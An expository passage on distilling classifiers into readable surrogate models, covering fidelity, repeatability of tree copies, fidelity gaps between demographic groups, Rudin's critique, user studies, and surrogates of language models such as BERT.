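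Ba and Caruana trained some shallow networks on the true labels and others on the scores of an accurate deep network. On speech sounds and small photographs, the shallow copies reached accuracies that researchers had previously obtained only with deep models, in some cases with no more adjustable weights than the deep originals. The shallow networks trained on the true labels were less accurate, so the shallow architecture could represent a better decision function than training on those labels had produced.

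This result distinguishes what an architecture can express from what it tends to learn, which the Lending Club remark conflates. A successful copy is evidence of the first, while direct training shows the second. Ba and Caruana's shallow networks could express functions that they tended not to learn when trained directly.

Their conclusion concerns accuracy, however, and doesn't establish that the shallow copies and the deep networks have the same decision function.

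*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) concludes that they do. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so it can recognise an edge or a texture wherever it occurs. Urban and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of ordinary and convolutional layers to copy an accurate convolutional network, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies did not need to be as deep as the original, but those without several convolutional layers could not approach its accuracy with a comparable number of weights.

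The limit on the number of weights matters because an ordinary layer with enough weights can do everything a convolutional layer does, by repeating the same values for every patch. A very wide network with a single hidden layer can also approximate any continuous function. So the experiment is evidence about networks of practical size, trained by the methods available, and can't show that convolution or depth is necessary in principle.

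The second qualification matters more because Stanton and colleagues found that ResNet-20 failed to copy itself even after very long training. An architecture's failure to copy a different one therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the capacity to do so. Urban and colleagues searched widely for good training settings, which makes poor training a less likely explanation for the failures they found. Still, as in the benchmark experiments, a successful copy is stronger evidence than a failed one.

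### Describing where two models differ

Disagreement rates and error consistency measure how much two classifiers differ, but they don't identify which cases the classifiers treat differently. In their audits, Tan and colleagues identified such cases by subtracting one additive model from another, a method that doesn't work for trees.

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) compares two classifiers by building their surrogate trees together. The joint surrogate tree contains a copy of each classifier. The copies share tests where they can and branch separately where the classifiers require it. The reader can then see the regions where the copies give different answers and the reasoning they share.

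Suppose the old program of the lender from the first section approves anyone with at least two of a job, a home and savings, and its new program also requires a job. A joint tree can test for a job first. For applicants who have one, both programs approve if there is a home or savings, so the copies share all their tests. For applicants without a job, the new program approves no one, while the old one approves those with both a home and savings. The programs therefore differ on only one of the eight combinations of cues.

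A tree trained only to predict disagreement could isolate the same group, but it would not show that both programs treat employed applicants alike and approve most of them. Haldar and colleagues argue that people need this context to relate a difference to what they already understand about a model. In their experiments, the joint trees stayed concise and described the differences as faithfully as simpler approaches did.

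The method is useful when a company replaces a classifier with a retrained version, and it could also compare two architectures. An analyst could train the densely connected and plain networks separately on the Lending Club loans and build a joint tree for the pair. The tree might show that the networks differ mainly on large loans to people with short credit histories.

Errors in the copies can create differences that the classifiers don't have, or hide real ones. If two classifiers disagree on 4% of loans and each copy disagrees with its own original on 5%, the copies may disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 14% of loans, so most of the apparent difference could be copying error. An analyst who can still query both classifiers can check each region directly by submitting realistic loans from it to both and counting how often their outputs differ.

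## Repeatability and the case against surrogate explanations

An analyst who copies the same classifier twice, with fresh query points each time, may get two different trees. Since the classifier hasn't changed, the difference must come from the copying. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, argue that a tree can explain a classifier only if repeating the copying would produce the same tree. They make an exception for a tree that replaces the classifier, because it then explains its own decisions, even if its shape is partly due to chance.

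### Rebuilding the same copy

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on each of eight datasets and built 200 tree copies of each forest, with up to 31 tests per tree. For half of the copies, they drew all the query points at the start (between 3,150 and about 28,000, nine times the number of training cases). For the other half, they used their own procedure, which can draw up to 500,000 points for each test. They counted two trees as the same only if every feature and cut-off value matched.

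| Dataset | Different trees in 100 rebuilds, fixed sample | Times the commonest tree appeared | Different trees in 100 rebuilds, up to 500,000 points per test | Times the commonest tree appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
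| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the datasets, the fixed sample never produced the same tree twice. Both kinds of tree agreed with the forests on roughly 80% of cases or more, with no significant difference between them, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed this instability. The journal version, *Approximation trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2024), reports that changing the limit on query points affects only how often the same tree recurs, not fidelity or accuracy.

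The count is strict, because it treats a tree as new even if only a cut-off near the bottom changes slightly. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, ignored cut-offs when comparing trees and used smaller trees, with at most three levels of tests. They copied random forests trained on two breast cancer datasets, one of mammograms and one of cell samples. They also tried falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules that start with the highest-risk cases, and short formulas found by an evolutionary search. The table shows the share of 100 rebuilds that had the most common structure.

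| Copy | Mammograms, 1,000 points | Mammograms, up to 100,000 points | Cell samples, 1,000 points | Cell samples, up to 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

Even with the looser definition, two analysts who each used 1,000 query points would often have published different trees. Choosing the most common of many such copies would not have solved the problem. With 1,000 points, the most common rule list for the mammograms began with patients aged 60 or over whose tumours had ill-defined margins, and only 19% of the lists began with irregularly shaped tumours. With more points, that share rose to 94%.

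### Near-tied tests

A tree-growing program has to choose one test at each node, even if another is almost as good. In the mammogram experiment with 1,000 points, the first test was whether the tumour had an irregular shape in at least 64% of the trees, and whether its margin was well defined in at least 27%. A reader would conclude that the forest relies mainly on shape or mainly on the margin, depending on which tree they saw. The first test also determines which cases reach the later ones, so a change at the top can alter the whole tree.

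The choice between surrogate trees sometimes hardly matters. For the cell samples, some trees split first on the radius of the nucleus and others on its perimeter, which are nearly the same measurement. But two trees with 90% fidelity, meaning that each agrees with the original classifier on 90% of inputs, can disagree with each other on as many as 20%.

The procedure that Zhou, Zhou and Hooker developed checks each test for close rivals before adding it to the tree:

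1. Generate a batch of query points that reach the node, and have the original label them.
2. Score each candidate test by how much it reduces the mixture of classes.
3. For each rival of the leading test, estimate the probability that a fresh batch would put the rival ahead.
4. Add up these probabilities. If the total is above the allowed limit, which was 10% in the experiments, draw more points and repeat.
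5. If the number of points reaches a fixed maximum, accept the current leader.

With two candidate tests, the program calculates the new batch size n′ from the current size n:

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²

Here p is the current probability that a fresh batch would reverse the order, α is the allowed probability, and z is the normal cutoff for each. Suppose the program has drawn 1,000 points and α is 10%. If p is 30%, the program needs about 6,000 points. If p is 45%, it needs about 104,000, and if p is 49%, about 2.6 million. The number rises so fast because halving the gap between two tests quadruples the points needed to separate them. If tests tie exactly, as they do among the lender's three one-cue copies, no number of points is enough.

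The 10% limit applies to each test separately. If all 31 tests in a tree had an independent 10% chance of changing, rebuilding would produce the same tree about 4% of the time. The experiments reproduced the same tree more often because adding up the probabilities overstates the risk, and many tests have no close alternative.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues tried maximums of 10,000, 100,000 and a million points per test. All 100 rebuilds had the same structure only at a million. Fidelity averaged about 95% and did not improve much as the maximum rose. The researchers expect that a large enough fixed sample would give similar stability, but their procedure has the benefit of showing how many points each test needs.

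Using only the original model's training cases as query points can make the tree repeatable, because the program always receives the same points, but the tree then depends on which cases happened to be collected. In an experiment on two artificial problems in the 2024 version, the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 1,000 cases. Trees fitted directly to those cases varied more and matched the original less well than trees fitted to large numbers of slightly altered cases.

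The procedure doesn't address variation in the original model. A forest trained on different patients might have a different decision function, and then even perfectly repeatable copies of the two forests would differ. For random forests, Zhou and colleagues added a rule that stops the tree when the variation left at a node could be due to noise in the forest's training. In a simulation where the data had only one real split, 497 of 500 trees made that split and none went further. In two studies on real data, the trees reached their size limit before this rule applied, so they left out real structure in the forests.

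One of these studies used an 88-question test for depression. The most common tree uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest's diagnosis about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues propose it as a quick screening tool, so it might replace the forest. The other tree approximates a forest trained on the Broward County records to predict reoffending (not the COMPAS score that Tan and colleagues audited). One of its 15 tests, which applies to 918 of the 7,214 people, checks whether the defendant is African American. An auditor who found this test in a single tree would need to know how often it reappears when the distillation is repeated before concluding that race affects the forest's predictions for that group.

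A test that appears every time the copy is rebuilt can still mislead, because a greedy program may make the same poor choice each time. Repeatability rules out error from the random choice of query points, but it doesn't show that the copy captures what the original uses.

### Fidelity for different groups

A copy can also be repeatable and have high overall fidelity but match the classifier poorly for a particular group. Suppose a copy agrees with a lender's classifier on 950 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. It agrees on only 70 of the 100 applicants who belong to a minority, and on 880 of the other 900, so its fidelity is 70% for the minority and 97.8% for everyone else. The overall figure would also be 95% if fidelity were 50% for the minority and 100% for everyone else.

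Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of the data, fitted the copies on another 30%, chose settings on 10% and tested on the last 10%. The global copies were additive models and small decision trees. The copies received group membership as a separate input only when the experiment specified it.

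The table gives two fidelity gaps for copies of the neural networks, in percentage points and averaged over five runs. The first is how far fidelity in the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Cases | Groups | Additive copy: worst group below overall / between groups | Tree copy: worst group below overall / between groups |
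|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | sex (2) | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | race (5) | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | sex (2) | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | race (2) | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the bar exam copies are much less faithful for one racial group than the overall figure suggests. This result needs some caution. The test set has only about 2,000 law students in five groups, so some groups may be small. Picking the worst of several noisy figures also tends to exaggerate the gap. With a logistic regression as the original, the largest shortfall on this dataset was 3.7 points. (The study's most extreme figure, 21.4 points, comes from LIME, a local method.)

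The gap between groups also depends on the measure used. When a tree copied the logistic regression for intensive care, fidelity differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but the AUC, calculated against the original's labels, differed by 8.1 points. An analyst who reported only fidelity would have missed a large difference in how the copy ranks patients.

One possible cause is that the largest group dominates the fit. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes this failure for any single model fitted to a mixed population. It also notes that if several groups are equally common but behave differently, the model may fit an average that describes none of them. Suppose a lender's score rises with age for half of the applicants and falls equally fast for the other half. A linear copy that uses only age would be flat, which is wrong for both halves.

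But group size doesn't explain all the gaps. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the overall average is the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the cases. For income, the tree's shortfall of 1.1 and gap of 3.4 imply that the better-served group makes up about a third of the cases, so the copy was less faithful for the majority. Balagopalan and colleagues also repeated examples from the smaller groups until the tree's training data contained equal numbers from each. This did not reliably reduce the gaps, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care.

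They then retrained the bar exam network to make its pass predictions less unequal between racial groups. The tree's average fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUC gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. In another experiment, they used only intensive-care features that contain almost no information about sex. The fidelity gaps nearly disappeared, though for trees the AUC still differed by up to 6.6 points. These results suggest that the gaps depend on the data, the original model and the type of copy, so no single correction is likely to remove them.

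Low fidelity in a group doesn't always distort a comparison between groups. Suppose the lender's classifier approves half of the minority in the example above, where the copy disagrees with it on 30 people. If the copy wrongly approves 15 people and wrongly refuses 15, it still approves half. If all 30 errors are refusals, it approves only 20%, and a reader may wrongly accuse the lender of discrimination. Errors in the other direction could hide a real difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the copy's gap in approval rates differs from the original's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1.

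Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on a classifier and an explanation of its predictions. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. The researchers took their assumptions about human behaviour from studies of other tasks, and they call for studies with real users to check the result.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

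Rudin's objection applies even to a copy that passes both tests. A copy that disagrees with the original on a tenth of cases is wrong about the original in those cases, while one that never disagrees makes the original unnecessary. In either case, the owner should have trained a readable model from the start. Rudin warns that explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm.

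The argument may even understate the problem, because a copy can be wrong about how the original works even where their answers agree, as the tree copy of the VPN detector was. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* uses the same reasoning as Rudin to criticise a method that simplifies part of an image-and-text model instead of training a copy. The method explains the simplified model and presents the result as an explanation of the original, but *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* argues that the result does not describe the original.

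An owner can follow Rudin's advice only if a readable model is accurate enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people never try to build one, and that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. In the known-answer tests, additive models copied from the neural network predicted as well as it did on some tasks but not on others. TREPAN's copies were more accurate than trees trained directly on the true labels, so an owner may get the best readable model by training a black box first, copying it, and using the copy to make the decisions. This would meet Rudin's objection, because the copy would have to explain only its own decisions.

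An auditor usually can't replace the black box with a readable model, because the auditor doesn't own the original. The journalists who obtained the COMPAS scores, for example, could not replace COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes how Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. A critic could have trained a readable model of air quality, but it would not have described the model Google was using. To learn about that model, the critic would have had to study its outputs.

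Disagreements between a copy and its original can also be informative. For any case that the original has already decided, the analyst can check whether the copy gives the same answer and withhold the explanation if it doesn't. At 90% fidelity, 100 of every 1,000 cases would need separate examination. They may share a feature that the copy lacks, or all fall in one branch of the tree. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, measure the fidelity of each rule in a copy separately, along with the share of cases it covers, so that users can see which rules to trust. This answers part of Rudin's objection, but a person whose case the two models decide differently still has no explanation, and even when they agree, the copy may have reached the answer for different reasons.

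A copy that always agrees with the original may not remove the need for a simpler explanation either, because exact equivalents can be enormous, as the theory section showed. Yuan and colleagues find the same problem with close approximations. Trees have to be deep and large to imitate complex models accurately, which defeats the purpose of making a readable copy. But accepting this reply means accepting much of Rudin's case, since it implies that a copy short enough to read will often disagree with the original on some inputs.

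Her argument is therefore strongest against an owner who could use a readable model but keeps a black box and justifies its decisions with a copy. It is weaker against an auditor who uses the copy to decide what to investigate and then tests the original, as Jacobs and colleagues did with attack detectors.

### What to report about a copy

Researchers have also shown that someone can choose a copy that makes a discriminatory model look fair, a risk Balagopalan and colleagues call "fairwashing". Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treat this as part of a wider limit on methods that explain a trained model without looking inside it. They argue that observational data can't establish whether explanations are fair unless the analyst also makes causal assumptions. A reader given only a copy and one fidelity figure therefore has little reason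 to trust either.

The report should first describe how the analyst generated the query points, how many of them the original model labelled, and which separate inputs the analyst used to measure fidelity. If some of those separate inputs are synthetic, the report should give a separate fidelity figure for real cases, because fidelity can differ widely between real and synthetic inputs, as it did for the bank's mortgage tree.

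It should also give fidelity for each group that the explanation might affect, with the number of test cases. If a group has 100 test cases and the measured fidelity is 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. It should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because they can cancel out in a comparison of approval rates. When several copies are available, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the one with the highest fidelity in its worst-served group than the one with the smallest gap between groups, since a copy with no gap can be equally poor for all of them.

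The analyst should rebuild the copy with fresh query points and report how much it changes. Useful figures include the number of different structures, how often the most common one appears, and how often the copies make the same decisions. The report should define what counts as the same structure, since ignoring cut-off values makes a tree look more stable. The number of rebuilds also matters, because even if 20 rebuilds all give the same tree, the chance that the next one differs could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If another test would have worked almost as well as the one chosen, the report should name it. For example, readers of the mammogram tree should know that the tumour's margin could have taken the place of its shape.

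These figures describe the copy but don't measure what people learn from it. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them. They argue that giving groups similar explanations is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, two applicants could receive equally faithful trees, but only one might be able to work out what to change before applying again.

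## Studies with people who read the copies

Even a faithful and repeatable copy is useful as an explanation only if people understand the original better after reading it. Researchers have measured this in three easily confused ways: by asking people questions about the copy, by asking them to predict what the original will do with a new case, and by checking whether they can find a fault in the original.

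Suppose an analyst reads the copy that approves everyone with a job and refuses everyone else. If a researcher asks what the copy does with an applicant who has a home and savings but no job, the analyst will correctly answer "refuse". That answer would be wrong for the lender's program, which approves anyone with two of the three cues. If the lender's written policy is never to lend to people without jobs, the program violates it, and the analyst can't discover this from the copy.

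### Questions about the copy

Bastani and colleagues tested trees from their extraction program, described in the benchmark section, on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The original model was a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Each student answered five questions about a tree copy with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and five about an ordered rule list extracted from the same forest. For example, students had to say how the copy classifies patients over a certain age who are otherwise healthy and take no medication, and which patients a stop-smoking programme should target, according to the copy.

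Overall, the students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list apply to patients who take arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

Lists are difficult because the reader has to keep all the earlier lines in mind to understand any one of them. Written as a list, the lender's rule could be "refuse if there is no job and no home; otherwise approve if there are both; otherwise approve if there are savings; otherwise refuse". Someone who reads only the third line will think that savings are enough for approval, but an applicant with savings but no job or home is refused at the first line.

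The same students also compared two copies of a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. One was a 15-node tree and the other a decision set, an unordered collection of rules. They did at least as well with the tree on the three questions, but the difference was not significant. Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the answer options to each copy and tested only one pair of copies per problem, so the results may depend on those particular copies as well as on the format.

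Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, studied decision-set copies of a neural network that classifies people as depressed or healthy. Their program builds two-level sets, in which an outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as smokers who don't exercise, and inner rules give the network's predictions for that subgroup. The researchers randomly gave each of 33 people a two-level set, an ordinary decision set or a rule list, and asked five questions. One was whether the reader could be absolutely sure from the copy that a 65-year-old woman would be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her.

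Another 11 people answered the same questions using two-level sets that the researchers had rebuilt around the features in each question. The table gives the results, first published in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017).

| Copy | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level decision set | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
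| Rule list | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |
| Two-level set rebuilt for each question | 98.3% | 78.3 seconds |

If the 33 people were divided evenly, each of the first three accuracy figures comes from about 55 answers, and accuracy with the two kinds of decision set differs by only about three answers. Neither paper reports a significance test. The differences in time are much larger. Rebuilding the set halved the time again, but the researchers knew which features each question would concern, whereas an auditor would have to decide what to ask before getting this benefit.

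Lakkaraju and colleagues had also planned to test the local method LIME. In preliminary discussions, people found it almost impossible to answer such questions with LIME, because it doesn't specify where each local copy applies. The researchers instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use, and all 12 chose the two-level set. This is evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't show how well anyone understood the network.

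Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the rules in the copy, so the accuracy figures don't show whether participants were right about the network. A participant could have scored 100% with a copy that misrepresented it. In the same paper, two-level sets with an average of ten conditions per rule had a fidelity of about 80%, so someone who applied such a copy without a mistake would still be wrong about the network for about one patient in five.

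Other readability research examines simple models on their own, rather than as copies of another model. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared these three formats with inexperienced users. Such a comparison can help an analyst choose a format for a copy, but it does not measure how well the copy's readers understand the original.

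### How size affects the reader

*Interpreting Random Forests* describes the branching structure of tree copies as intuitive to interpret, but this may depend on the tree's size. A tree with 15 tests may be intuitive, but few people would say that of the 899-node tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted from an attack detector. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people are less accurate at simulating longer explanations, which means working out by hand the answer for a given input.

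The studies of tree and decision-set copies are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the copies differed in format as well as size. In the diabetes study, the larger copy was easier to read. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would have to give people small and large trees copied from the same original and ask the same questions about each.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined three components of size in decision sets: the number of lines, how often variables are repeated, and whether some terms stand for intermediate concepts. For example, a lender's rules might define "settled" as having a job and a home, then use that word in later rules. This shortens the rules but gives the reader a definition to remember. Lage and colleagues tested these variations in two domains with three kinds of task: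 predicting the output, checking whether a given output is consistent with the explanation, and deciding whether a change to the input would change the output.

Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, warn against equating simplicity with comprehensibility. They argue that doing so can produce oversimplified models that are neither accurate nor easy to understand. Even at the same total length, a few long rules can be harder to follow than many short ones.

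An analyst who wants readers to predict the original has to balance two effects of size. A larger copy can match the original more often, but readers make more mistakes in applying it. Let f be the copy's fidelity and r the share of cases for which the reader works out the copy's answer correctly. With two classes, and if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the copy's, then

share of the original's answers predicted correctly = r·f + (1 − r)·(1 − f)

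The second term covers cases where the copy disagrees with the original, but the reader misapplies the copy and so arrives at the original's answer. Suppose a small tree has a fidelity of 85% and readers apply it correctly 98% of the time, while a large tree has a fidelity of 95% and readers apply it correctly 80% of the time. Readers would predict 84% of the original's answers with the small tree and 77% with the large one. If they applied the large tree correctly 92% of the time, they would predict 88%, and it would be the better choice. Choosing between the trees therefore requires considering both fidelity and ease of reading.

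### Predicting the original

Bastani and colleagues checked whether the correct answers to students' questions about each copy were also true of the original. For a question about how the tree classifies a group of patients, they calculated which class the forest gives most often to that group. For a question about quitting smoking, they changed the smoking feature and calculated whether the forest's predicted risk fell. They did not ask students to guess the original's predictions.

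Four of the five diabetes questions could be checked this way. All four of the tree's answers were true of the forest, as were three of the four from the rule list. On the pole-balancing problem, all the answers from both copies were true of the original. These numbers are very small, and a copy whose answers held for the original only half the time would still get all four right one time in 16. A copy can also match the forest's most common answer for a group and be wrong about many of the people in it.

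A direct test would show people the copy and then have them predict the original's answers to new cases, with or without the copy still in front of them. Two experiments from 2025 use similar designs for other kinds of explanation. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study explanations of an image classifier's decisions, then predict its answers for new images shown without explanations. A control group makes the same predictions but never sees any explanations.

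The control group is essential because people, like separately trained networks, can often agree with a good classifier just by giving the right answers. Images the classifier gets wrong are therefore a better test of whether an explanation has taught people anything about the classifier.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predict the next move of an AI agent in a grid world, first without an explanation and then with explanations from three methods. They also report whether each explanation seems to contain invented details. Comparing each person's own predictions takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but some of the improvement on later attempts could come from having more time to think about the case. A group that predicted each move repeatedly without explanations would show how much.

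### Finding faults in the original

In the diabetes study, the copy also helped people find a real fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection or abdominal pain, as low risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known relationship with diabetes risk. The physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may have recommended ways to reduce their risk.

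Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest's predictions and in the patient records. The records also supported the physician's explanation, since older patients with high cholesterol had a higher risk of diabetes if they had no previous visits than if they had one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for people whose risk was low partly because they were receiving it.

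A ranking of the forest's most important features would not have revealed this, because none of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the 40 most influential features. Across all patients, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk (0.008), but among those over 50 with high cholesterol the correlation was −0.098.

Bastani, Bastani and Kim report in a later working paper, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, that three physicians examined the tree, and they credit the physicians with discovering the problem. No comparable group of physicians looked for faults without the tree, so the study can't show how much the tree helped. The forest was also a poor classifier, which may have made faults easier to find. Its F1 score was 0.24, while labelling every patient "high risk" would have scored 0.21 if 11.8% of the test patients had diabetes, as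 in the full dataset.

The pole-balancing questions came closer to a controlled test of fault-finding. In theory, the program's action should not depend on where the cart is, and students had to say whether this was true of the copy. In both copies the action did depend on the cart's position, as it did in the original program, probably because the original's training simulations always started from a similar position. Most students answered correctly, but the question had told them which property to check, which an auditor usually has to work out.

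In a small study in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two domain experts explored a random forest with a visual tool and described their thoughts as they worked. Their tasks included finding the class that the forest misclassifies most often and explaining how it recognises one type of glass. The study had only two participants and no comparison group, so it could reveal problems with the tool but couldn't measure whether the tool helps people find more faults.

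Bastani and colleagues suggest that if an expert approves a faithful decision-tree copy of a black box, the owner can deploy the black box with more confidence that it has no serious bias. But Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading copies with high fidelity can greatly increase people's trust in a classifier they would otherwise reject. An expert's approval of the copy is therefore weak evidence about the black box unless there is reason to think the copy would have revealed a serious fault.

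None of these studies compares how many real faults professional auditors find with a copy and without one. Researchers could test this by planting flaws, as in the audit of clinical models described earlier, and giving a copy to only one of two groups of auditors. Both groups would need equal time and equal freedom to query the original, and the researchers would have to count false alarms as well as discoveries.

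The experiment would need far more auditors than the handful of experts in the existing studies. If 40% of auditors could find a planted flaw without a copy and 60% could find it with one, an experiment with one flaw per auditor would need nearly 100 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving each auditor several classifiers to examine would reduce that number.

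## Experiments on language models

The students could follow the tests in the diabetes tree because a database already listed each patient's age, diagnoses and medication. A text classifier receives only a string of words, so an analyst who wants to distill it into a readable tree also has to define the features that the tree tests.

### Why text is harder to copy

A moderation classifier labels each message on a website as allowed or forbidden. To copy one, an analyst first needs inputs to query it with. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, and almost none of them are sentences. A copy fitted to random strings would learn how the classifier treats gibberish, so the analyst has to start from real messages, just as copying an image classifier requires starting from real images.

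The analyst must next choose which features the copy should test. The analyst could create one yes/no feature per word, but that gives 10,000 features and discards word order. "The tenant threatened the landlord" and "the landlord threatened the tenant" contain the same words, so a copy with these features must give both the same label.

Questions about meaning, such as "does the message threaten someone?", make a more readable tree. But a person or another language model must answer them for every message, and mistakes in the answers affect the copy's fidelity. Suppose the original forbids exactly the messages that contain a threat, and the copy uses the same rule. If the answers about threats are wrong for 5% of messages, the copy's fidelity is only 95%, even though its rule is right. A shared mistake is harder to notice. If the original and the model that answers the questions both mistake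 a dialect for threatening language, the copy can have perfect fidelity, and its reader will believe that the original forbids only threats.

Reward models score a language model's responses during training. The training depends mainly on which of several responses to the same prompt scores higher. Suppose 90% of the variation in scores is between prompts and 10% is between responses to the same prompt. A copy that reproduced only the differences between prompts would have an R² of 0.90 but would do no better than chance at picking the higher-scoring response to a prompt. An analyst should therefore measure how often the copy and the reward model put responses to the same prompt in the same order, as the physicists did with pairs of jets.

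### Pronouns and occupations

Ozaki and colleagues avoided most of these problems by copying a language model's behaviour on a single type of sentence. They argue that copying a whole language model could be computationally infeasible, but that a surrogate can focus on the inputs of interest. They built surrogates for two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that predict a missing word. The sentences followed a template from an earlier study of the same models: "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]".

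The template allows five periods, nine places and eight occupations, which makes 360 sentences. Each sentence becomes a list of 22 yes/no features, one for each period, place and occupation. For example, "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" has a "yes" for "after 1970", "Africa" and "singer", and a "no" for the rest. The models can fill the blank with any word, but "he" and "she" are the most likely, so the researchers treated the choice between them as a two-class problem.

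The trees depended mostly on occupation, followed by period and place. Half of the most common rules that Ozaki and colleagues extracted from them predicted "she" for nurses. Another 46% predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers or boxers, and the rest predicted "she" for fashion designers or dancers. These results agree with those of the earlier study, which extracted rules by a different method.

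The researchers set TREPAC's theoretical bound to allow disagreement on up to 20% of sentences. Because there were only 360 sentences, they could also measure the disagreement exactly. The table gives averages over ten runs, with 409 query points per tree.

| Original | Agreement on query points | Fidelity on all 360 sentences | Sentences where the tree differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 99.8% | 99.1% | 3.2 |
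| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 97.3% | 9.8 |
| BERT-base | 97.8% | 96.0% | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.0% | 94.4% | 20.2 |

The trees were trained on many of these sentences. If TREPAC drew its 409 query points uniformly at random, with replacement, they would include about 245 different sentences and leave out about 115. For RoBERTa-base, roughly 5 of the 20 disagreements would be on sentences used in training and 15 on the others, so the tree's fidelity on new sentences would be about 87%. The same estimate for BERT-large is about 98%.

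The fidelity figures also need a baseline. A copy that always answered "he" would agree with a model on 87.5% of the sentences if the model chose "she" only for nurses, but on only 62.5% if the model also chose "she" for dancers and fashion designers.

The trees show clearly that these models associate some occupations with a gender. They can't show whether the models do the same in a job reference or a news story, or for occupations that aren't in the template.

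### Using an open model as a stand-in

Researchers often study a language model whose weights are public, rather than build a simpler copy of a commercial one, and hope that their findings apply to the commercial model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested when this is justified. Unlike distilled copies, its stand-ins were not trained on the original model's answers. They are also still neural networks, though researchers can inspect their internals.

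The main experiment used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions that each come with a passage containing the evidence. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the log-odds are 2.2. They then deleted one sentence of the passage at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so the sentence's attribution is 1.8.

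Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity, which need different access to the two models.

| Fidelity | What it compares | Access to the stand-in | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds on the same questions | Output probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Attribution | Changes in log-odds after the same deletions | Output probabilities | Output probabilities |
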